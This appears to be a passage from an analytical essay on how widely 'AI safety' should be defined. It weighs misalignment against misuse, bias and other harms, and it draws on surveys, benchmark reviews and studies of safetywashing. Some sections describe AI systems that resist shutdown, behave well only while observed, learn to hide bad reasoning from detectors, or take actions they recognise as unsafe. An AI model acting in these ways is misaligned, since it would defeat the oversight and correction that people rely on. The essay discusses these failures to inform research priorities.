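| *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Adding 0.1 to *a* improves the outcome by 0.1 × *b*, and adding 0.1 to *b* improves it by 0.1 × *a*. If both improvements take the same effort, raising the lower chance does more good. In the last row, which is close to MIRI's outlook, alignment work is five times as valuable as work on everything else. Someone who thinks alignment will probably turn out fine should prefer to work on the other risks, even though alignment is still just as necessary.

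Raising *a* is unlikely to cost the same as raising *b* by the same amount, though. Suppose alignment is so hard that a budget that could raise *b* by 0.1 would raise *a* by only 0.01. In the last row, spending it on alignment would add 0.005 to the chance of a good outcome, while spending it on the other risks would add 0.01. Extreme pessimism about alignment can therefore weaken the case for working on it.

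MIRI reasoned similarly but did not turn to the other risks. In 2020 its leaders became pessimistic that its research would succeed in time, and it has since moved much of its effort to public communication and policy. MIRI now says the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody has solved alignment. MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt.

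In the model, a halt could raise both chances, because it would give researchers more time for alignment and governments more time for everything else. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a halt on roughly those grounds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, but they list geopolitical instability and misuse as dangers alongside misaligned superintelligence.

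The model also leaves out some ways the two chances affect each other. Some alignment methods make AI easier to direct, and so easier to misuse. If work that raised *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 also lowered *b* from 0.8 to 0.75, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.45, the same as if *b* had risen to 0.9 and *a* had stayed at 0.5.

### A hard problem that is nobody's job

MIRI divides the technical problem into outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into it at all. It considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty. Developers train an AI by rewarding or correcting its behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

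Like Christiano, MIRI points out that evolution gave people tastes, such as the one for sugar and fat, rather than the goal of passing on their genes. Sugar and fat were once good signs of nourishing food, but the taste for them now leads people to junk food. MIRI expects an AI to pick up similar stand-ins for what its developers want, which work during training but fail in a world that the AI has changed.

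Testing may not reveal misalignment. MIRI compares it to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. Yudkowsky adds that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes those thoughts and partly teaches the AI to have ones that are harder to detect. Building a machine that will let people switch it off is also difficult. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. MIRI tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an agent that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one.

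Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without one, he worries that researchers have to find the simple, reliable methods by trial and error, and may get only one trial that counts.

The experiments on emergent misalignment fit MIRI's claim that developers have poor control over what a model learns. But the researchers noticed the change in the models' behaviour, and OpenAI's team could undo most of it. None of these models was more intelligent than the people who tested it, so the repairs are more reassuring about present systems than about future ones.

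The claim that no institution deals with misalignment was easy to defend in the early 2000s but has weakened since. Governments had police forces for crime, health agencies for epidemics and ministries for unemployment, but nobody had the job of controlling machines more intelligent than their makers. More recently, MIRI has cited OpenAI as an example. OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company had given it far too few resources.

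By 2026, however, Google DeepMind treated misalignment as one of two main areas of its safety work, and the British government had an institute that studied advanced AI. MIRI can correctly answer that neither has shown it could align a superintelligence. But gradual disempowerment seems at least as neglected, since no agency has the job of preventing it either.

MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help. Whoever ran it would face a crowd of people with strong incentives to oversell their own proposals, and would have to pick out the few who can recognise a fatal flaw. If MIRI is right, that is a reason to halt AI development, but also a reason not to expect much from moving researchers from other areas into alignment.

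### Would a broad field choose easier problems?

Yudkowsky accuses almost everyone in AI safety of choosing problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He says the field has no way to recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. A definition of AI safety that included chatbot manners and self-driving cars would presumably make this worse by giving researchers many more problems that yield quick results.

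Soares makes a related complaint about policy in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book. For years he watched acquaintances warn politicians about terrorists who use chatbots, in the hope that the politicians would then consider larger dangers. He says this has produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. He accepts that deepfakes and AI-assisted bioterrorism are real problems, but thinks their remedies, despite some overlap, are quite different from those for a race to build machines that nobody can control.

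Yudkowsky's criticism applies more strongly to alignment research than to the umbrella framing. Many of the people he accuses already say that their goal is to make AGI safe. A narrower name for the field would not change their incentives, and alignment also has plenty of easy problems, such as making a chatbot more polite. A funder who shared his worry could ask each applicant whether their method would still work on a system that understood the test better than the tester did. That would exclude a lot of work now called alignment.

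He also gives no count of papers or grants, and some critics think the imbalance is the opposite. AlgorithmWatch, which studies how AI affects society, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. It says longtermism and effective altruism, two movements that have promoted concern about existential risk, receive a disproportionate share of resources. Both complaints could be correct if long-term risk attracts a lot of money but most of it goes to the easier parts.

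A broad list of risks can even help people with a narrow priority. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down advanced AI projects. It hopes the switch will attract wider support than a ban, because governments could also use it in smaller emergencies, such as a flood of false information from bots during an epidemic.

### How experts rank misalignment

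The most direct comparison of misalignment with other AI risks is Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. The survey used the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years.

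The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information, so misalignment was not among them. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at 9% if organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. This was 8 percentage points lower than their estimate without new measures, which was therefore about 17%.

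The 17% is higher than the 12.8% for false information, which made the top five. The experts apparently thought misalignment would do less harm on average but was more likely to end in catastrophe. The misalignment estimate was also close to those for competitive dynamics (16.6%) and concentration of power (18%), which had margins of error of several points either way.

The ranking probably understates concern about misalignment. The category of dangerous capabilities, which had the highest chance of catastrophe at 21.5%, explicitly includes harm from misaligned systems. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack counted the same as human extinction. The estimates covered only the years to 2030, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2035 would have had little reason to give misalignment a high probability.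 Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how easily people could reduce each risk, which someone setting priorities would need to know.

Misalignment looks less important when researchers name their own worries. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's autumn 2025 article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports what 3,718 of them wrote. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%. Alignment and control came up in 4.0%, and existential risk in 3.4%.

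These percentages measure what comes to mind first. A researcher who believed there was a 5% chance of human extinction might still write "fake news", because it is already happening. Many researchers may fit this description. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question didn't mention misalignment, so the answers also cover extinction through war or terrorism.

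Answers depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the audience, who had chosen to attend, answered a similar question before the discussion began, and their average was 50.5%. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. They warn that experts on a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do.

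### How much are the estimates worth?

Sceptics say there is little evidence behind these numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume machines would outperform people at every task. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and if others declined for the same reason, the results would overstate concern.

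Individual estimates of the chance of "doom" also differ too much to count as measurements of the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and the people listed may mean different things by "doom".

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the premise behind the high estimates. It calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and predicts that AI will transform society over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. It treats misalignment as one risk alongside accidents, arms races and misuse.

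Some readers accept part of MIRI's case. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer agrees that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular wish for people to live happily would end humanity, but thinks the book should have defended its later assumptions much more fully. A review in Lawfare lists the book's reasons for expecting superintelligence: companies plan to build it and would profit from it, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics forbids it. These are good reasons to think superintelligence is possible and that people will try to build it. They don't show that its makers will still use today's methods, which is a condition of MIRI's gloomiest forecasts.

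Defenders reply that uncertainty about the risk is not reassuring. MIRI admits that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, but says it would be a fallacy to conclude that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones, just as a lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning because it can only win or lose. It thinks bad outcomes are more likely because most goals an AI could have would be fatal to people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the more modest argument that even subjective estimates are useful for setting priorities. Governments and funders have to divide their money between risks, and ignoring a danger because its probability is uncertain amounts to treating that probability as zero.

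The modest defence seems right, but the lottery comparison assumes what MIRI needs to prove. Developers train an AI on human writing, reward behaviour they like and discard versions that behave badly, so its goals aren't drawn at random from all possible goals. If this training usually produces goals close to the intended ones, the share of possible goals that would be fatal hardly matters, but MIRI's pessimism is much easier to justify if the AI merely behaves well while observed. Experiments so far, on systems too weak to overpower anyone, show that training can go wrong in unexpected ways and that people can sometimes correct it.

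## How many kinds of harm should AI safety cover?

If misalignment is one risk among several, we still have to decide which other risks AI safety should include. It could cover only catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, AI-enabled coups and loss of control. Or it could also cover hiring software that discriminates, chatbots that reveal private information, fabricated news, and companion apps that worsen their users' loneliness. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the wider field.

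### Three places to draw the line

Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The size of the harm doesn't matter, so work on a biased loan program belongs to the field just as much as work on a machine that might escape human control.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but wouldn't stick to it. Philosophers distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides how they apply a word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that, in practice, people in AI safety often use one of two narrower concepts. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, and a project counts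 as AI safety only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing racial bias from loan software | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts if the team uses engineering methods |
| A philosophical argument that intelligent agents would seek power | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
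| Detecting unusual inputs to today's models | Counts | Counts only if it would help against future catastrophes | Counts |
| Using AI to create a new form of political representation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Even the wide definition leaves some things out, as the last row suggests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on how AI could help people flourish, and much of the work on whether those who use AI to govern others have a right to do so. They also say that methods for challenging an algorithm's decision often aim at justice for people already harmed rather than at preventing harm. That distinction is hard to maintain, because someone who overturns a wrongful loan refusal avoids most of the harm.

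### What a definition is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They want one that explains what typical projects in the field have in common and helps reduce the harm AI systems cause.

Those who favor a broad scope point out that most technical work consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to make models withstand attacks, train them on people's preferences, or work out what happens inside them. None of this work is specific to catastrophic risks. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A researcher who studies only the bomb-making instructions will miss this shared cause.

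The Engineering Conception, by contrast, is too narrow, because it leaves out the argument about power-seeking, one of the main reasons people worry about misalignment. A definition even wider than the Safety Conception would include projects with no common aim.

This is a good argument against limiting the field strictly to catastrophe, but people can also treat catastrophe as the centre of a field with vague edges, as Wikipedia's entry roughly does. An experiment on hate speech could belong in such a field because researchers can learn from it about risks involving bombs.

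Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities by how well each would reduce harm. In the Safe Scenario, researchers rank projects by how much harm they expect them to prevent, and politicians choose which experts to consult by how much the experts know about preventing harm. The Catastrophic Scenario works the same way, except that only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, every harm counts, but only engineering projects and engineers are eligible. They conclude that the Safe Scenario would reduce harm the most, because researchers in the other two would automatically rank some useful work lower.

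### Would a wider field choose better projects?

That conclusion is nearly true by definition. The researchers in the Safe Scenario always pick the project they expect to prevent the most harm, so having more projects to choose from can't make their best option worse. But real researchers also pick projects because they have the data, because a supervisor is interested or because they need a publication by spring. Widening the field makes more projects eligible without changing any of those reasons.

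A wider choice of projects can make the result worse if people misjudge some options more than others. Suppose a panel can fund only one project. One on catastrophic risk would prevent 100 units of harm, and one on rude chatbots would prevent 10. The panel can measure rudeness well, but it finds the catastrophe so speculative that it estimates the first project would prevent only 5 units. If its remit covers both projects, it will fund the chatbot project and prevent 10 units of harm, whereas a panel restricted to catastrophes would have prevented 100. But if the catastrophe project really would prevent only 5 units, the panel with the wide remit prevents twice as much harm as the restricted one. The benefit of a wide remit therefore depends on how well people can compare very different harms.

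There is some evidence that they do this badly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. It selected them using a definition of AI safety almost as wide as the Safety Conception. Ranking harms on merit requires knowing how likely and how severe each one is, but only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the scale used. About 79% of the 210 relied on pass or fail rates.

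Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested only for risks that their designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of offensive prompts. Only two could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour. This is what one would expect if researchers preferred harms that are easy to test. But Yu and colleagues treat their counts only as indicative, and they had no comparison group of researchers working only on catastrophes, who might have had the same preference.

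Yu and colleagues also show how to make a better comparison, by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 98% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content, but sexual requests were more than a hundred times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations. By this formula, out of every million requests of all kinds, the model would answer roughly 11 about self-harm and 9,000 for sexual content. (The paper prints a figure equivalent to 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) This calculation leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could easily matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

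In another illustration, they estimated the possible harm from chatbots' answers to American teenagers about suicide attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated harm was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's model, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate is rough because it depends on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice, and on grades from an AI system that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30. Still, it gives a company some idea of where better answers would help most. Nobody has an equivalent method for comparing bad advice to teenagers with a small chance of human extinction.

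### Would catastrophic risks lose out?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect some readers to worry that their wide field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. If this work prevents more harm than other work, researchers in the Safe Scenario will put it first anyway. If it doesn't, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect, the Catastrophic Scenario is the more dangerous one, because its researchers are working on the wrong things.

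The reply works for their imaginary community, but the worry was that a panel in a real one may undervalue whatever it can't measure. Their suspicion is also a judgement about priority, and they give no estimates to support it. Someone who compares risks by expected deaths, and takes even a small chance of extinction seriously, will think that catastrophes would rank highest in most fair comparisons. In that case, a wide field that ranked projects well would do much the same work as a narrow one, and the choice of definition would matter less than either side supposes.

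Harding and Kirk-Giannini also give arguments that don't depend on perfect ranking. Suppose two teams run nearly identical experiments on a current model, but only one adds a paragraph about how the results might apply to superintelligence. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team has done AI safety research. Such paragraphs are mostly written by people who already share the field's outlook, so the definition in effect selects researchers by their beliefs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that researchers can check work on existing systems more easily than work on systems nobody has built, and that experts on social harms may have useful ideas about catastrophes.

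The argument about the two teams is persuasive, although a narrow field could deal with the problem by judging experiments on their methods and ignoring the papers' introductions. It is less clear that people would neglect social harms if AI safety excluded them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare what three versions of the AI safety community would achieve, but researchers in AI ethics already study bias and privacy. The exclusion would do more damage in politics, since a minister who calls a meeting on "AI safety" may not think to invite those researchers.

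Their practical proposals are fairly modest. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences and in the same journals. They also want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe. Funders and conference organisers could make the changes asked of them without agreeing on any definition of AI safety.

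### What 383 papers were about

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a review of published research to argue for a broad field. It warns that defining AI safety by existential risk may exclude researchers who want safe AI but approach the subject differently. The definition may also give the public the impression that the field is only about extinction, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

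On 1 November 2023 they searched two large indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, which here meant starting from 11 important papers and following the links between them and other work. After reading the titles and abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

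The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, as when an image classifier fails because a photograph is blurred or somebody mislabelled the training pictures. A lack of monitoring, which included systems whose workings nobody can understand, was second, followed by badly specified systems and a lack of control. The less common types were unsafe exploration (for instance, a robot that tries something dangerous while learning), deliberate attacks, and conditions that change over time. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, such as a system that resists correction.

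Misalignment is spread across this list. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put mismatches between a system's goals and people's preferences under lack of control, the fourth most common type. The papers that discuss existential risk directly fall under the rarest type.

The search method made this result more likely. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning for a program that works well on messy data, so a search for it was bound to find many papers about noise. The rule about motives should have removed some of them, but a researcher can mention safety in an opening paragraph without thinking of herself as part of the field. The search also excluded online forums and most preprints (papers released before peer review), where much of the research on misalignment first appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions and ask readers to interpret the findings with caution. The findings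 are also nearly three years old.

Most of the review's eight types concern whether machine-learning systems work reliably. None of them is discrimination, misinformation or harm to wellbeing, though privacy comes up under two. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want people to see AI safety as an extension of the safety work done in fields such as aviation and medicine, which is closer to the Engineering Conception than to the field Harding and Kirk-Giannini have in mind. Taken at face value, the review is good evidence that AI safety covers more than existential risk, but even then it is much weaker evidence that researchers already treat social harms as part of the field.

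### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the meaning of "safety" has widened, but they don't say whether it should have. Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way words for harm tend to cover more over time. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and vertically to milder cases, such as a single unintended slight.

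Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the research field behind safety engineering, where "safe" usually means that a system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Compared with this standard, "safety" in AI has expanded to cover more kinds of harm, including social injustice and existential risk, and less severe harms, such as anxiety, loneliness and other harms to wellbeing that fall short of serious psychological injury. They link this change to the technology, since a chatbot, unlike a nuclear power station, can flatter a lonely teenager.

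In Fearnley and Habli's analysis, extinction is as new a kind of harm as bias, which neither camp would expect. That conclusion depends on the starting point, though. They acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, and AI safety was concerned with superintelligence from early on. It is also odd to call extinction new when death is the clearest example of harm in safety science. They answer that existential risk includes the loss of human agency and of the ability to create a worthwhile future, which safety engineers never had to consider.

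They see two benefits in the wider meaning. One is that people who assess an AI system are more likely to notice how different risks combine. The other concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If "safe" can mean many things, a company that writes a safety case has to say which harms it considered, how far it reduced them and for whom. That would be an improvement, but only if a regulator or customer insists on the details. Otherwise the company can say its product is safe without explaining what it means, and people may interpret the claim differently.

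The main drawback Fearnley and Habli describe is conflict within the field. Some researchers who work on present systems object to the inclusion of existential risk, because they don't want people to associate them with effective altruism or longtermism. Others object to the inclusion of social justice. Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, he complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover human rights, the United Nations' development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun".

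They also quote Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist at Semafor, who compared AI safety to the American workplace safety agency. He asked readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers in their jobs. Both critics fear that the field will take on too much and that its name will lose its specific meaning.

Albergotti's comparison is more convincing for a regulator than for a field of research. "Medicine" is a useful word even though it covers both acne and cancer. But medicine has specialties with their own names and methods, and health economists have ways of comparing a year of life with a year free of pain. AI safety has few agreed specialties and no common measure of harm, so the objection is stronger now than it might be once the field develops.

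A vague word can also be useful. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets different groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it is. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights" counted discrimination as a safety problem. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that didn't become law, focused mostly on mass casualties and enormous financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

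Wang values the ambiguity of "safety" because it keeps the word's meaning open to political argument. At the 2023 summit Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" But Wang warns that the word can also hide disagreements. American limits on chip exports to China are largely about competition. When politicians present them as a safety measure, people may forget to ask whether tension with China makes a catastrophe more likely.

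Fearnley and Habli recommend that researchers and policymakers state which conception of safety they are using. This would take little effort and make the next problem easier to spot.

### When a bigger model looks like a safer one

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies can pass off general improvements in AI as progress on safety. For example, a company might train a larger model that gives fewer false answers on a test of truthfulness. It could then announce that the model is safer, although it had only made the model bigger, and any competitor's bigger model would have improved in the same way.

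To find out which tests allow this, Ren and colleagues first measured general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, logic and medical knowledge, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The models' capability scores are *B* × *p*, where *B* is the table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and *p* is the list of weights. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation between the models.

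Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability and compared this ranking with the models' ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

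| Subject | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Recognising what is moral | ETHICS | 82.2% |
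| Behaving morally in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Avoiding bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −37.3% |
| Avoiding bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Avoiding bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |

According to *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a post about the study, around half of the safety tests were highly correlated with capability. The correlation can depend heavily on how researchers measure a property such as calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for getting more answers right, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. Another calibration measure, which doesn't reward accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

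A test with a high correlation can still be useful. A patient who consults a chatbot benefits from more accurate answers, whatever the reason for them. Ren and colleagues object only to crediting safety research with improvements that would have happened anyway. The correlations they found might exist partly because companies with the best models can also afford the most safety training. But when the researchers repeated some of the tests on models that hadn't yet been trained to be chatbots, several of the correlations were nearly as strong.

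The results for supervision are harder to interpret. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions that researchers use in experiments on supervising advanced AI. A high score shows that a model knows a lot of science and doesn't measure how well anyone could supervise it. So Ren and colleagues have a good reason not to treat GPQA scores as evidence of safety, but that doesn't show that supervision methods fail.

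### Does a wide definition invite safetywashing?

The study gives a reason to keep social harms within AI safety, although Fearnley and Habli cite it as a warning against confusing safety with other good qualities, which seems to count against a wide field. Its tests of bias were among those least related to capability, so removing social harms would have removed some of the tests that are hardest to abuse. The tests of preferences and supervision, which are much closer to the concerns of people who put misalignment at the centre, were among those most closely related to capability.

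Bias tests can still mislead. Another part of BBQ has questions that state the answer clearly, which its designers included for comparison. Scores on these questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "safety-washing" for a different abuse, in which a company talks at length about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. They associate this abuse with the narrow definition. The two abuses need different safeguards. A wide definition makes it harder for a company to ignore the harm its products do now, but it doesn't stop the company from presenting an ordinary upgrade as a safety measure.

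Ren and colleagues would limit AI safety research to goals that researchers can show are separate from general improvements in capability, whatever type of harm is involved. A project on bias could qualify under this rule, and one on alignment could fail to. The rule also excludes some work that counts under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, which requires only that the work aim to prevent harm. For example, engineers might teach a payment agent to read invoices more accurately so that it stops sending money to the wrong account. Ren and colleagues would probably call that capability research.

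Their rule seems better for deciding how to spend a safety budget, because the company already has good reason to improve the agent's reading. It would be a poor rule for deciding whether to let the agent handle money, since a customer needs to know about misreadings as well as hidden aims. The Safety Conception also has a weakness here, because it depends on a project's aim, and any company can say that it aims to prevent harm.

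The models in the 2024 study were far weaker than current ones, so the exact correlations may be out of date. Later researchers have shared the concern and looked for better measures. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing how much an AI system helps people carry out malicious tasks. A company couldn't easily use such a test to present a more capable model as safer, because greater capability would tend to make the result worse.

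Researchers have also built safety tests for AI agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. It also reports that agents often take actions they recognise as unsafe. This resembles the 2024 results, in which more capable models knew more about morality but didn't behave better.

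*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, finds that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than their general progress would have predicted, so at least some safety research on agents would meet the standard that Ren and colleagues set.

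## Does the framing change which research gets done?

The definition of AI safety matters more if it changes what researchers work on. Most of the evidence comes from counting papers and checking who co-wrote them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general machine learning or language processing conferences, and three specialised in ethics or trustworthy AI.

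They searched for 114 terms from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers, of which 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms and 9.5% both. They labelled authors in the same way, from the terms in all their papers, and linked co-authors in a network. The network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

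Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people with the same label. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations were with other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, they found much less separation, so chance doesn't explain the pattern.

The 83.1% is hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaboration among people who work exclusively on one side, but 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists. It is also higher than the figure for either community. Perhaps it includes collaborations between authors who each work on both subjects, which would hardly be evidence of a divide.

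The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the fields is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the divide between the fields.

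Their figures for chains of five steps also suggest a milder divide than their word "schism" implies. Such a chain connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. It connects 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

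The study can't show whether work on misalignment crowds out work on other dangers, because its list of safety terms includes misuse and arms races as well as power-seeking, while deepfakes and job losses are on its ethics list. It also doesn't show that the names keep researchers from working together. A sociologist who interviews warehouse workers and an engineer who inspects the inside of a language model would probably write few papers together even if both called their field AI safety.

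### Forums, careers advice and prizes

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how people in the AI safety community come to agree on which problems matter. It covers the community's web forums and careers advice, its forecasting of AI progress, its research papers and its prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

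They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know whether the technology she is learning to build is ethical. She joins a student group that reads books about superintelligence, finds related forums, and chooses a career in reducing the risks of AI. She then builds language models at a technology company and, in her spare time, reads the forums' papers on how to make such models safer. By then the community has influenced both her choice of job and her idea of what a safety problem is.

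*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this work to warn of a monoculture in which researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation and share jargon. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, suggesting that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's bad habits by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

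The student's story is a plausible account of how a framing could affect research. A person who learns about AI safety from discussions of superintelligence will probably look for problems that would matter if a superintelligence existed. But the student might have sought out the group because she was already worried about superintelligence. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and did not study AI ethics in the same way, so they can't say whether students in that field follow a similar path to different problems.

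### The same conferences, counted differently

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI safety researchers work on discrimination. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by main subject. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290), overtaking the share on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it central.

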